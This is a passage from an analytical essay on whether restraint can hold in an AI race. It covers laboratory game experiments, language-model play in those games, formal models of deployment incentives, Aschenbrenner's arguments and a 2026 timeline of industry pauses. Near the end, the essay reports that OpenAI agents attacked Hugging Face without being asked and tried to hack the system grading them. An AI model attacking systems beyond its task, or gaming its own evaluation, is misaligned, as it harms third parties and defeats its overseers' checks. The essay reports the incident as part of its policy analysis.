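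Restraint persisted because many players refused to race first. From day seven on, 36 of the 94 followed grim trigger in at least 80% of their games, although they earned less than the others. In a survey at the end, 33 of these 36 said they had meant to play this way. Others had given up on restraint, including one who wrote that "it became evident that I was only being cheated over and over again".

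The payoffs help explain why the others stopped shifting to earlier rounds. Each player got 5 points if both held back, 3 if both raced, 7 for racing alone and 1 for holding back alone. If 40% of players never race first and everyone else races from round eight, a selfish player could respond in several ways.

| A selfish player's plan | Against a player who never races first | Against a player who races from round eight | Average |
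|---|---|---|---|
| **Race from round seven** | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| **Race from round eight** | 48 | 44 | 45.6 |
| **Race only in round ten** | 52 | 42 | 46 |

Moving one round earlier is now no better than waiting until round ten. If only 10% of players never raced first, waiting would earn 43 points on average, and the selfish players would keep moving earlier.

Mao and colleagues simulated learning with different shares of players who never race first. Without any such players, restraint unraveled all the way to round one. With 40%, it stayed stable for 4,000 games, and around 10% were needed to prevent complete unraveling. The 10% figure also follows from the payoffs, because if everyone else races from the start, planning to restrain until round ten beats constant racing once more than 10% of players never race first.

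This resembles the reasoning in the 1982 model, except that the committed players really exist and selfish players learn how common they are. Embrey and colleagues found less support for it in their own data. Removing the most cooperative students from their simulations made restraint unravel somewhat faster, but the effect seemed limited.

Mao and colleagues' setting also favored restraint. The temptation to race was relatively mild, and participants could have guessed that they would meet the same people again. Even anonymous players may treat a fixed group better than strangers they meet only once.

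Rivals who get only one race for a decisive prize may behave more like people playing their first game than like people with weeks of practice. In the first game of Embrey and colleagues' easier eight-round version, 57% of students restrained themselves in round one, and 26% still did so in round eight. Inexperienced people are thus slower to race at the end, but also less reliably restrained at the beginning. Governments and companies may partly make up for their lack of practice by having analysts reason through the endgame in advance.

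### Known and random endings

In theory, a known last round removes the threat of retaliation, while a random ending can preserve it. Dal Bó (2005) had some participants play games with a known length of two or four rounds, and others play games that ended at random after the same number of rounds on average. People restrained themselves more when the ending was random. Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed the games with a known end and found that almost nobody showed restraint in round one of the two-round games, and that restraint was low and falling in the four-round games.

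Normann and Wallace (2012) found a weaker effect in much longer games. Average restraint was not significantly higher with a random ending than with a known one, although the type of ending affected play near the end. Restraint increased with the expected length of the game.

Practice may explain much of the difference. Dal Bó's participants played a series of short games, so they repeatedly saw what happened in a last round. In a single long game, people can restrain themselves for most of the rounds under either rule, and a collapse in the last few rounds barely changes the average.

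Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked participants what they thought the other player would do. The participants' answers were generally accurate, and they correctly expected play to develop differently in games with a known end than in games with an indefinite one. This suggests that a player who holds back early in a game with a known end may expect the rival to hold back too, and has not necessarily overlooked the end.

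### Who stops first in the centipede game?

Backward induction implies that the first player in the centipede game should take the larger share of the money immediately. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's 1992 experiment, this happened in only 37 of 662 games. Players passed at every turn in 23 games, so most games ended in between.

McKelvey and Palfrey explained this by assuming, as in the 1982 model, that each player has a small doubt about the other. The committed types in their model are altruists who always pass, and about 5% of players had to be altruists for the model to fit the data well.

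Another possible explanation is that people can't follow the backward reasoning. Researchers have tested this with chess players, who practice looking ahead. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2009) found that chess players with higher ratings were more likely to stop, and that every grandmaster in their experiment stopped at the first opportunity. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff (2011) tried to replicate the finding with 16 grandmasters, but none stopped at the first opportunity.

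These results are hard to reconcile, and the number of grandmasters was small. But the second study at least shows that skill at looking ahead doesn't make people stop at once. A grandmaster can understand the argument and still pass, because passing earns more on average if the other player is likely enough to pass too. Similarly, a government that understood the endgame could still hold back if it thought its rival would do so for another year.

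Larger stakes weaken restraint in some centipede experiments. In a three-player version, James Parco, Amnon Rapoport and William Stein (2002) found that players who gained more money by stopping were more likely to move toward the backward-induction outcome with practice. This finding is more relevant to a decisive prize than most results from the prisoner's dilemma, where the last round is usually worth no more than any other. Even the larger laboratory stakes are tiny compared with those that governments or companies might see in artificial general intelligence, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in such a race.

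### A laboratory race with a prize

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses the race for a 100-point prize described earlier, in which Unsafe choices speed up progress but raise the risk that the winner loses everything. The main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online, each of whom played a company.

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The designers tested maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. The maximum applied to a winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round, and the risk was proportionally lower for winners who had chosen it less often.

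The two main preregistered predictions were that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict the choice. But people chose Unsafe almost equally often at both risk levels, and attitudes to risk, measured before the race with a choice between gambles, had no significant effect.

The size of the prize may help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. The table gives a company's expected points, including its share of the 100-point prize, in a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe.

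| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | One Unsafe choice, rival always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 61 |
| **60%** | 59 | 103 | 27 |
| **90%** | 59 | 99 | 7 |

Even at the highest maximum risk, a single Unsafe choice adds about 40 points if the rival doesn't respond, because the player wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing everything. A higher maximum risk makes joint Unsafe play much worse but hardly reduces the temptation to get slightly ahead. The same conflict makes a prisoner's dilemma difficult. Participants may not have worked through these figures, however.

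After the planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices made from round two onward. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents' previous choices. When the race was level and a participant had just chosen Safe, their odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People whose first choice was Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, but the evidence for this was weaker.

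The evidence is weaker for the title's finding that falling behind leads people to choose Unsafe. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a participant who was one step behind than for one who was level. This difference was barely significant after adjusting for each participant's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without that adjustment (p = 0.113).

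But when a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe, being behind did not increase the odds of another Unsafe choice. Fear of falling behind is still a plausible explanation for some choices, but the experiment was not designed to isolate it. The researchers warn that the associations don't show causation, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

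Their computer model of how strategies spread adds only limited support. It compares players who always choose Safe, players who always choose Unsafe, and players who start with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy their opponent. The model reproduces the broad differences between the risk levels, but it fits the data best when success has very little influence on which strategies people adopt. It therefore leaves much of the variation between participants unexplained.

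Players aren't told which round will be the last, so the experiment doesn't test unraveling from a known end. In any round from the fifth on, they can expect four more on average. The chance of ending is also the same for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether people would choose Unsafe more often if they expected the prize sooner. Researchers could test that by keeping the prize and the risk fixed and comparing a 20% chance of ending with a 50% chance, or with an announced last round.

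### Language models that play to a known end

Several research groups have had language models play the same kinds of games. The models can play thousands of games under controlled conditions, but their choices may depend heavily on how the instructions are worded.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, tested the effect of a known ending on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, using the running example's payoffs. Each model played against every model, including a copy of itself. When the instructions gave the game's length as at least ten rounds, all the models restrained themselves throughout. When the instructions gave it as exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 raced in round ten of every game but never earlier, and the other four models never raced.

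GPT-5 raced in the last round, where racing pays, but did not take the next step of backward induction. In a game between two copies of GPT-5, both raced in round ten. If either had predicted this, it would have done better to race in round nine as well. The other models missed the gain from racing in the last round, which required no prediction about the rival.

In a separate test without a stated last round, Pal and colleagues added an instruction to maximize the model's own points. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro then showed little of this restraint and raced almost all the time. Restraint under neutral wording is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave if a company or government told it to win.

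### Which models respond to a shorter horizon?

Pal and colleagues also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. They tested this by asking each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round, rather than by playing out full games.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran full games in tournaments that mixed language models with simple programs such as tit-for-tat. They told the models to maximize their total score and gave them the payoffs, again those of the running example, and the chance that the game would end after each round. More successful strategies made up a larger share of the players in later stages of a tournament.

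| Model | Chance that the game ends after each round | Response to a shorter horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 10%, 25%, 75% | Restraint fell from 85% to 77%, then to 2% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 10%, 25%, 75% | Restraint went from 88% to 87%, then to 96% |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 10%, 25% | Restraint fell from 63% to 47% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 10%, 25% | Restraint stayed at about 80% |
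| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1% to 50% | Less restraint in round one and after joint restraint |
| **GPT-5** | 1% to 50% | Less restraint after joint racing or after racing alone |
| **GPT-4o** | 1% to 50% | No steady trend |
| **Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B** | 1% to 50% | No change |

The Gemini models' behavior changed most clearly in the direction that theory suggests. With the running payoffs, grim trigger can sustain restraint as long as the chance of ending is no higher than 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed restraint in most rounds when that chance was 25% and almost never when it was 75%. This fits the theory, but no tournaments used values in between, so the results don't show where its behavior changed.

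GPT-4o-mini's restraint led to its elimination by the third of five stages of the 75% tournament, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of tit-for-tat that starts by racing took over. The two language models still had close average scores, at 2.21 points a move for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.17 for GPT-4o-mini. The tournament's rules magnified small differences in score, so elimination makes GPT-4o-mini's strategy look worse than it was.

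Payne and Alloui-Cros also asked the models to explain their moves. The explanations often mentioned how soon the game might end, which Payne and Alloui-Cros regard as evidence that this reasoning influenced the decisions. But they ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as strategies spread or disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have raced at 75% partly because its rivals did, though most games at that setting were too short for it to respond much.

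The results in the table describe particular versions of the models, and the developers have since released newer ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 played differently, so the newer models may not play the same way as the versions tested.

### Language models in the laboratory race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, repeats the race with a prize using seven more recent models. The researchers compared 60 records of play from each model with the records of 340 people. The figures below cover the first five rounds.

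| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 73% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | Between 73% and 83% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it did not behave like a typical participant. People varied widely, with some nearly always choosing Safe and others nearly always choosing Unsafe, while most models kept to a narrow range of behavior. For example, people's records included all eleven patterns that the researchers identified, but all 60 of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two, both of which began with both players choosing Safe.

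The models also responded to different things. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap in progress between the two companies, and for two of the Gemini models, it was the maximum risk.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was in last place and in 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, a pattern that resembles fear of falling behind. The order reversed when one sentence in the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks. The model then chose Unsafe in 50% of its decisions in last place and 63% in the lead.

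A language model can also make sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. The researchers checked this with an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. The seven models may understand the race much better, but their moves alone can't show whether they do.

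Like the original, this version hides when the race will end and keeps the chance of ending constant. It therefore can't show whether any of the seven models would choose Unsafe more often as the prize came closer. Earlier models' responses to a shorter horizon don't show this either, because nobody in those games won a prize when play stopped.

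## The claim that restraint cannot survive close to superintelligence

No laboratory experiment can offer a prize like the one many people expect from superintelligence, so the claim that restraint must fail close to that prize depends mostly on argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former AI lab employee, made the best-known case for it in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

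Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful. He reasons that a government that takes AGI seriously enough to worry about its dangers will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. In a tight race, any arms control agreement would then be unstable, at least in the early phase around superintelligence, because it is too easy to abandon the agreement and sprint for the prize, which he calls "breakout."

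Aschenbrenner contrasts an AI agreement with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals substantially but kept thousands of weapons each, so neither could have overpowered the other with a crash program. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to cheat could threaten everyone else. He thinks an AI agreement would be like that if a lead of a few months were decisive.

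His argument has four premises:

1. The end is near, so little time remains in which to punish a breach.
2. The winner takes nearly everything.
3. The loser can't retaliate afterward.
4. Racing changes who wins.

Even if all four are true, they show only that restraint fails close to superintelligence. For restraint to unravel back to the present, both sides must also foresee when that period will begin, as in the earlier example, where both countries knew when the arrival probability would jump.

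### The suicide region

David Tan's *The Suicide Region* (2025), revised in May 2026 as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the strongest formal version of the argument. In his model, two countries can each deploy AGI at any time, and the game ends when one does. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning it does what people want. An aligned AGI is worth V, and the other country gets a share S of that value. If the AGI is misaligned, both countries lose D.

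| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| **First to deploy** | (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I |
| **The other country** | SπV − (1 − π)D |

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both rows, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the values of V between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a country there deploys even though it expects a net loss.

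Suppose I is 10, D is 100, the chance of alignment is 80% and the loser gets nothing. A country deploys once AGI is worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. If AGI is worth 30, for example, the country deploys because its expected payoff is −6 if it deploys first and −20 if it lets the rival deploy. Increasing D to 1,000 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 but raises the upper one to 262.5. Tan concludes that greater danger widens the suicide region without deterring anyone.

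He also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that frightens everyone, won't stop the race by itself. It may even speed the race up if each country thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. If a country thinks it has an 80% chance of achieving alignment and its rival has a 70% chance, it gains an extra 0.1 × D by going first. When D is 100, that gain covers the entire cost of deployment, so the country will deploy no matter how little AGI is worth.

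Tan's result depends heavily on leaving out the option in which neither country deploys. Each would then get 0, which is better than −6 or −20. He omits it deliberately, saying that Abraham and colleagues' RAND model covers the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way, in which each side takes the other's acceleration for granted. His model therefore explains why countries that have stopped expecting restraint don't return to it, but it doesn't show that they had to stop expecting it.

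The cancellation also requires the rival to deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. But in Tan's model, the chance of alignment rises with time spent on safety research. Suppose the rival would deploy later, when the chance of alignment had reached 90%. In the example where AGI is worth 30, deploying now yields 14 − 0.2D, while waiting for the rival to deploy yields −0.1D. The country should then wait if D is above 140, so the size of the disaster affects the decision once waiting makes the eventual system safer.

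### When the danger deters and when it cancels

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, from August 2026, includes the outcome that Tan leaves out. In its model, winning the race safely is worth W and losing it is worth −W. If anyone builds superintelligence, there is a probability q that the builder loses control, in which case each side loses D. If both sides build, they are equally likely to win. The table shows one side's payoffs.

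| | Rival holds off | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold off** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **Build** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival builds, the danger cancels as in Tan's model, and building is better by (1 − q)W. If the rival holds off, the danger exists only if this side builds, so holding off is better when q is above W/(W + D).

Hunter Ash, whom the essay quotes, thinks deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". That is roughly right if disaster is only as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

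Above the threshold, the race is a trust dilemma. A side does better by holding off only if the chance that its rival will also hold off is greater than (1 − q)W/(qD). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that chance must be above about 44% when q is 20%, and above about 81% when q is 12%. Aschenbrenner and Ash could therefore be right that countries will race, but they would race because of distrust, and better verification could change the outcome.

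The essay applies the 10% threshold to real leaders, noting that the heads of Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. But those estimates don't show how much they value winning. A commenter on the essay points out that an individual decision-maker may see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. For someone who values winning that highly, the threshold could return to about 50%.

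### Thresholds for a leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a lead to this kind of model. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and in the harshest version a safe loss is worth 0. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both states by an amount C. A state that wins after pausing has no such risk.

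A state's best choice depends on p, its rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. With the paper's main settings, a state that expects its rival to pause should pause too if C is at least 5.2p − 1. A state that expects its rival to race should pause only if C is at least 19.7p − 1. The leader has lower thresholds than the laggard because its rival is less likely to win. The next table applies these formulas to three sizes of lead.

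| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50% (no lead)** | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9: either both race or both pause | C above 8.9 |
| **73%** | C below 2.8 | C from 2.8 to 4.3: either both race or both pause | C above 4.3 |
| **88%** | C below 1.4 | C from 1.4 to 3.6: the leader pauses and the laggard races | C above 3.6 |

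These results partly support Aschenbrenner, who argues that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let the United States slow down at critical moments. With no lead, both states are sure to pause only if losing control is almost nine times as bad as winning is good. A large lead makes the leader willing to pause even when losing control is much less bad than that. But it also gives the laggard a reason to race. With the 88% lead, a laggard that races against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

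Unlike in Tan's model, a state can choose to pause if the danger is large enough, even if its rival races. Pausing ensures that the state won't lose control if it wins, so its choice affects the chance of disaster. Whether danger deters states from racing therefore depends on whether a careful developer still has a real chance of finishing first.

Speed matters less if luck decides more of the race. In the main settings, a state that races alone from a level start raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of technological uncertainty doubles, racing alone raises it only to 68%. The lower threshold for two level states then falls from 1.6 to 0.8, and the upper one from 8.9 to 2.2. A smaller prize also helps, lowering the thresholds in the main settings to 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing.

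The title refers to a moratorium, but in the formulas one of the states always builds superintelligence, even if both pause. "Pausing" therefore means slower and perfectly safe development. A government that expected a moratorium to prevent it from ever getting superintelligence would have less reason to accept one than the thresholds suggest.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control has been rising since 2023, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. In one poll, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This evidence shows growing concern, but it is little help in estimating how much danger a government would accept for a chance to win.

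### More than two competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study a race among firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms in their model grows, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda gives the same reason as Tan: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Below the critical level, AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but below that level they can also make it safer, because each firm can do more safety work.

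In this model, rivals respond to restraint by slowing down, whereas Aschenbrenner expects them to exploit it. If one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors also put less into speed, even though they value coming first, and all the firms can end up better off. The commitment is hard to make credible, however, if the firm could secretly reverse it.

The model also gives some support to one of Aschenbrenner's own proposals. In *IV. The Project*, another part of the series, he predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American labs will more or less voluntarily merge into a government project. Fewer competitors would mean less pressure to cut safety work. But merging the American labs would not end the race with China, the race that worries him most.

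### What a loser could still do

Aschenbrenner illustrates a decisive advantage with the Gulf War of 1991. A US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into a few years. If progress is fast enough, he considers it plausible that a lead of months would be decisive.

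He even expects the winner to be able to disarm a nuclear power. Better sensors could find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles, and new defenses could shoot down the rest. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, gives reasons to doubt this. A country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attack on every launcher at once is unlikely to succeed completely. Dozens of warheads might survive, and the victim would probably launch them.

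Surviving warheads would protect the loser from conquest, so the winner would not take everything. They are less useful for enforcing an agreement to go slowly, since a threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's deployment of AGI is hard to believe.

A country that is falling behind could also act before the leader's advantage is complete. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner describes a limited window in which rivals would have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters. He sees this as a source of instability, but it also means that the trailing country can retaliate, at least for a while. Fudenberg and Koh mention two proposals for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China through this kind of threat. Judging by the RAND models, sabotage can support restraint only if the victim can recover and strike back.

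Aschenbrenner sees a place for agreement once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would then offer China and others noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and they would accept limits on superintelligence in return. As with penalties imposed after AGI arrives, nobody could enforce this deal against the winner of a truly decisive prize. If something could enforce it, such as nuclear weapons that survived, the two sides could use it to support an earlier agreement too.

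The loser's share would have to be large to remove the incentive to deploy first. With the figures from Tan's example, the suicide region disappears only when the loser gets at least 40% of AGI's value, or almost 49% if D is 1,000. Making the first country to deploy pay for a disaster would have a similar effect, although a court would be unlikely to collect damages after an existential one. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the gains from the race to fund safety research. Faster progress in safety would shrink the suicide region by lowering its upper limit, the value at which deploying AGI becomes worthwhile.

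### From a forecast to a chance per year

People usually give a date for how near AGI is, but the RAND model uses a probability of arrival. A forecaster whose median is m years away thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving within m years. If the chance is the same every year, the annual chance is 1 − 0.5^(1/m). A median of two years means about 29% a year, six years about 11%, and 24 years about 3%.

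The choice of which event to treat as the prize matters as much as the forecast date. Aschenbrenner suggests that AGI might arrive around 2027, but he expects the US arsenal to become obsolete only by the early 2030s. From late 2026, the first date is about a year away and the second perhaps six. If these are median dates, the yearly chance is 50% for AGI and 11% for the arsenal becoming obsolete. The later event is closer to the decisive prize in the models, so using a forecast of AGI as a forecast of the prize may greatly overstate how near the end of the game is.

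A median may also be conditional on AGI arriving at all. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 80% chance of ever arriving and, if it does, a median arrival time of 24 years. The chance that it arrives within 24 years is then 40% rather than 50%, or about 2.1% a year.

Assuming a constant chance is also a simplification. A forecaster with a two-year median may think that AGI is almost impossible in the next six months and very likely in the third year. In that case, restraint looks easier to sustain now than it would with a constant 29% chance, unless both sides expect it to collapse later.

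### Why reaction time matters more than years

A 29% chance per year is high only if rivals need a year to respond to a breach. In the RAND example where first and second place are 100 points apart, with yearly rounds and a two-year median, a country that breaks the agreement gains 7.3 points in expected prize value and loses 7.0 points in other ways, so restraint narrowly fails.

Now suppose the countries can detect and respond to a breach within a month. Each month brings one twelfth of a year's ordinary payoffs, and the chance that AGI arrives in a given month is 2.8%. The cheater gains only 0.7 points from its single month of better odds and loses 10.4 points from the breach, so restraint holds easily even though AGI is just as near as before.

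The next table gives the largest gap between first and second place at which restraint can last. As before, these are upper limits.

| Median wait for AGI | Chance per year | Largest gap, response within a year | Largest gap, response within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 year** | 50% | 40 | 530 |
| **2 years** | 29% | 96 | 1,460 |
| **6 years** | 11% | 650 | 9,100 |
| **24 years** | 3% | 9,700 | 123,000 |

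Countries that expect AGI in one year and can respond to cheating within a month can resist a larger prize than countries that expect it in two years and need a year to respond. In this model, therefore, restraint does not fail just because countries believe AGI is near. The prize must also be large compared with what a cheater risks, and the cheater must have enough time to profit before its rival reacts.

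Aschenbrenner could reply that events will speed up too. If a few weeks of automated research produce years' worth of ordinary progress, a month is a long time to go unnoticed. Better monitoring may also backfire close to the end. Tan expects it to calm the race as long as it shows that neither side can deploy soon. But once it shows that one side is about to succeed, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything.

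How much a fast response helps depends mainly on whether it removes the cheater's lead. In the table, it does so at once. If the first country to race keeps its better odds until AGI arrives, restraint fails at a gap of 100 points and a two-year median, whether rounds are monthly or yearly. Responding within a month instead of a year then raises the largest gap at which restraint holds only from 28 points to 41, and an instant response would raise it only to about 43.

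Real leads may shrink gradually. With monthly responses and a two-year median, restraint survives a gap of 100 if the cheater's advantage halves in less than about 16 months. With a gap of 1,000, the advantage has to shrink by about 68% every month, which seems unlikely unless the rival can copy what the cheater has done.

Aschenbrenner thinks copying would be easy at present. He expects China to steal the key algorithms, and perhaps finished models, unless American labs greatly improve their security. Better security would protect the American lead that he regards as essential for safety. It would also make an agreement to go slowly harder to sustain, because any lead gained by breaking the agreement would last longer.

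## What AI developers and governments did in 2026

During 2026, people inside the leading AI companies came to think that the end of the race might be close. In July, 1,171 employees of such companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. If expecting the race to end soon is enough to make restraint fail, developers' restraint should have declined as the year went on.

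In 2026, AI developers and governments talked about restraint much more than before and practiced slightly more of it, though developers kept releasing new models. The table sorts the year's main acts by what the developer or government gave up, whether the act depended on what rivals did, and whether rivals could check it.

| When | Act | Cost | Dependent on rivals? | Could rivals check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
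| **January** | Hassabis and Amodei favor a joint pause | None | Yes | Nothing to check |
| **February** | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | None, since it loosens a limit | Yes, on the size of its lead | Yes, the policy is public |
| **February–June** | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Part of its lead | No | Only the release date |
| **July** | Employees publish their letter | Little | Yes | Nothing to check |
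| **August** | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | A few weeks | No | No |
| **September 12** | Anthropic, then OpenAI, promise access for outside evaluators | Some secrecy | Anthropic's promise does not | Partly |
| **September 20** | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training | 11 days | No | No |
| **September 29** | Six companies sign a White House accord | Little | No | Partly, through auditors |
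| **September–November** | The US and China agree on AI talks and principles | Little | Yes | Hardly |
| **November** | Anthropic delays a training run | At least six weeks | No | No |

### Promises and a delayed release

Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin* that in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei said they would favor a pause if their competitors paused too. Taken literally, this describes a trust dilemma, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing without expecting to have to pause, as long as it thought at least one competitor would keep going.

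A month later, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Of everything the companies did in 2026, this fits the prediction best, because Anthropic gave up on restraint in close races, where restraint appears hardest in the models.

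According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches article that is otherwise scathing about Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of a lead of several months. This restraint applied to selling the model, not developing it. If the decisive prize is a system that a company builds and uses internally, a late product launch may leave the company just as close to the prize.

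### Incidents, pauses and a call to slow down

In their July letter, the employees wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might become necessary. Common knowledge that rivals are also worried can support cooperation, even though common knowledge of which round is last destroys it in the unraveling proof.

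That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Amodei, nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and they also tried to hack the system grading their performance. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which had had less severe incidents, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

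The columnist M.G. Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that leading developers were "sort of paused" by mid-August. He compared this to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the developers had no formal agreement. They also had no official body that could monitor all of them.

Pressure from staff grew in September. On September 8, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives." According to David Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Coxon left before his stock options vested, so he gave up more than he would have by signing a protest letter.

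Four days later, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check a company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to doing this whatever its rivals did. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments. Most of the slowdown depended on these two steps, which Anthropic could not take alone.

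Amodei said the evaluators were the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic already published risk reports hundreds of pages long, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). As Fudenberg and Koh suggested, such evaluators could reveal a company's progress sooner, if the company lets them publish their findings.

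Within nine hours, the heads of the four largest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Ben Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Altman's promise went further than an endorsement, because evaluators with that access could find things OpenAI would prefer to keep private.

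Trump objected that slowing down would hand the lead to China, while Chinese officials dismissed the proposal as a stalling tactic by American AI giants, according to World Journal's *AI的囚徒困境 惟賴默契與互信*, a Chinese-language commentary on the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Nvidia and Meta also opposed a slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry didn't need one and said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

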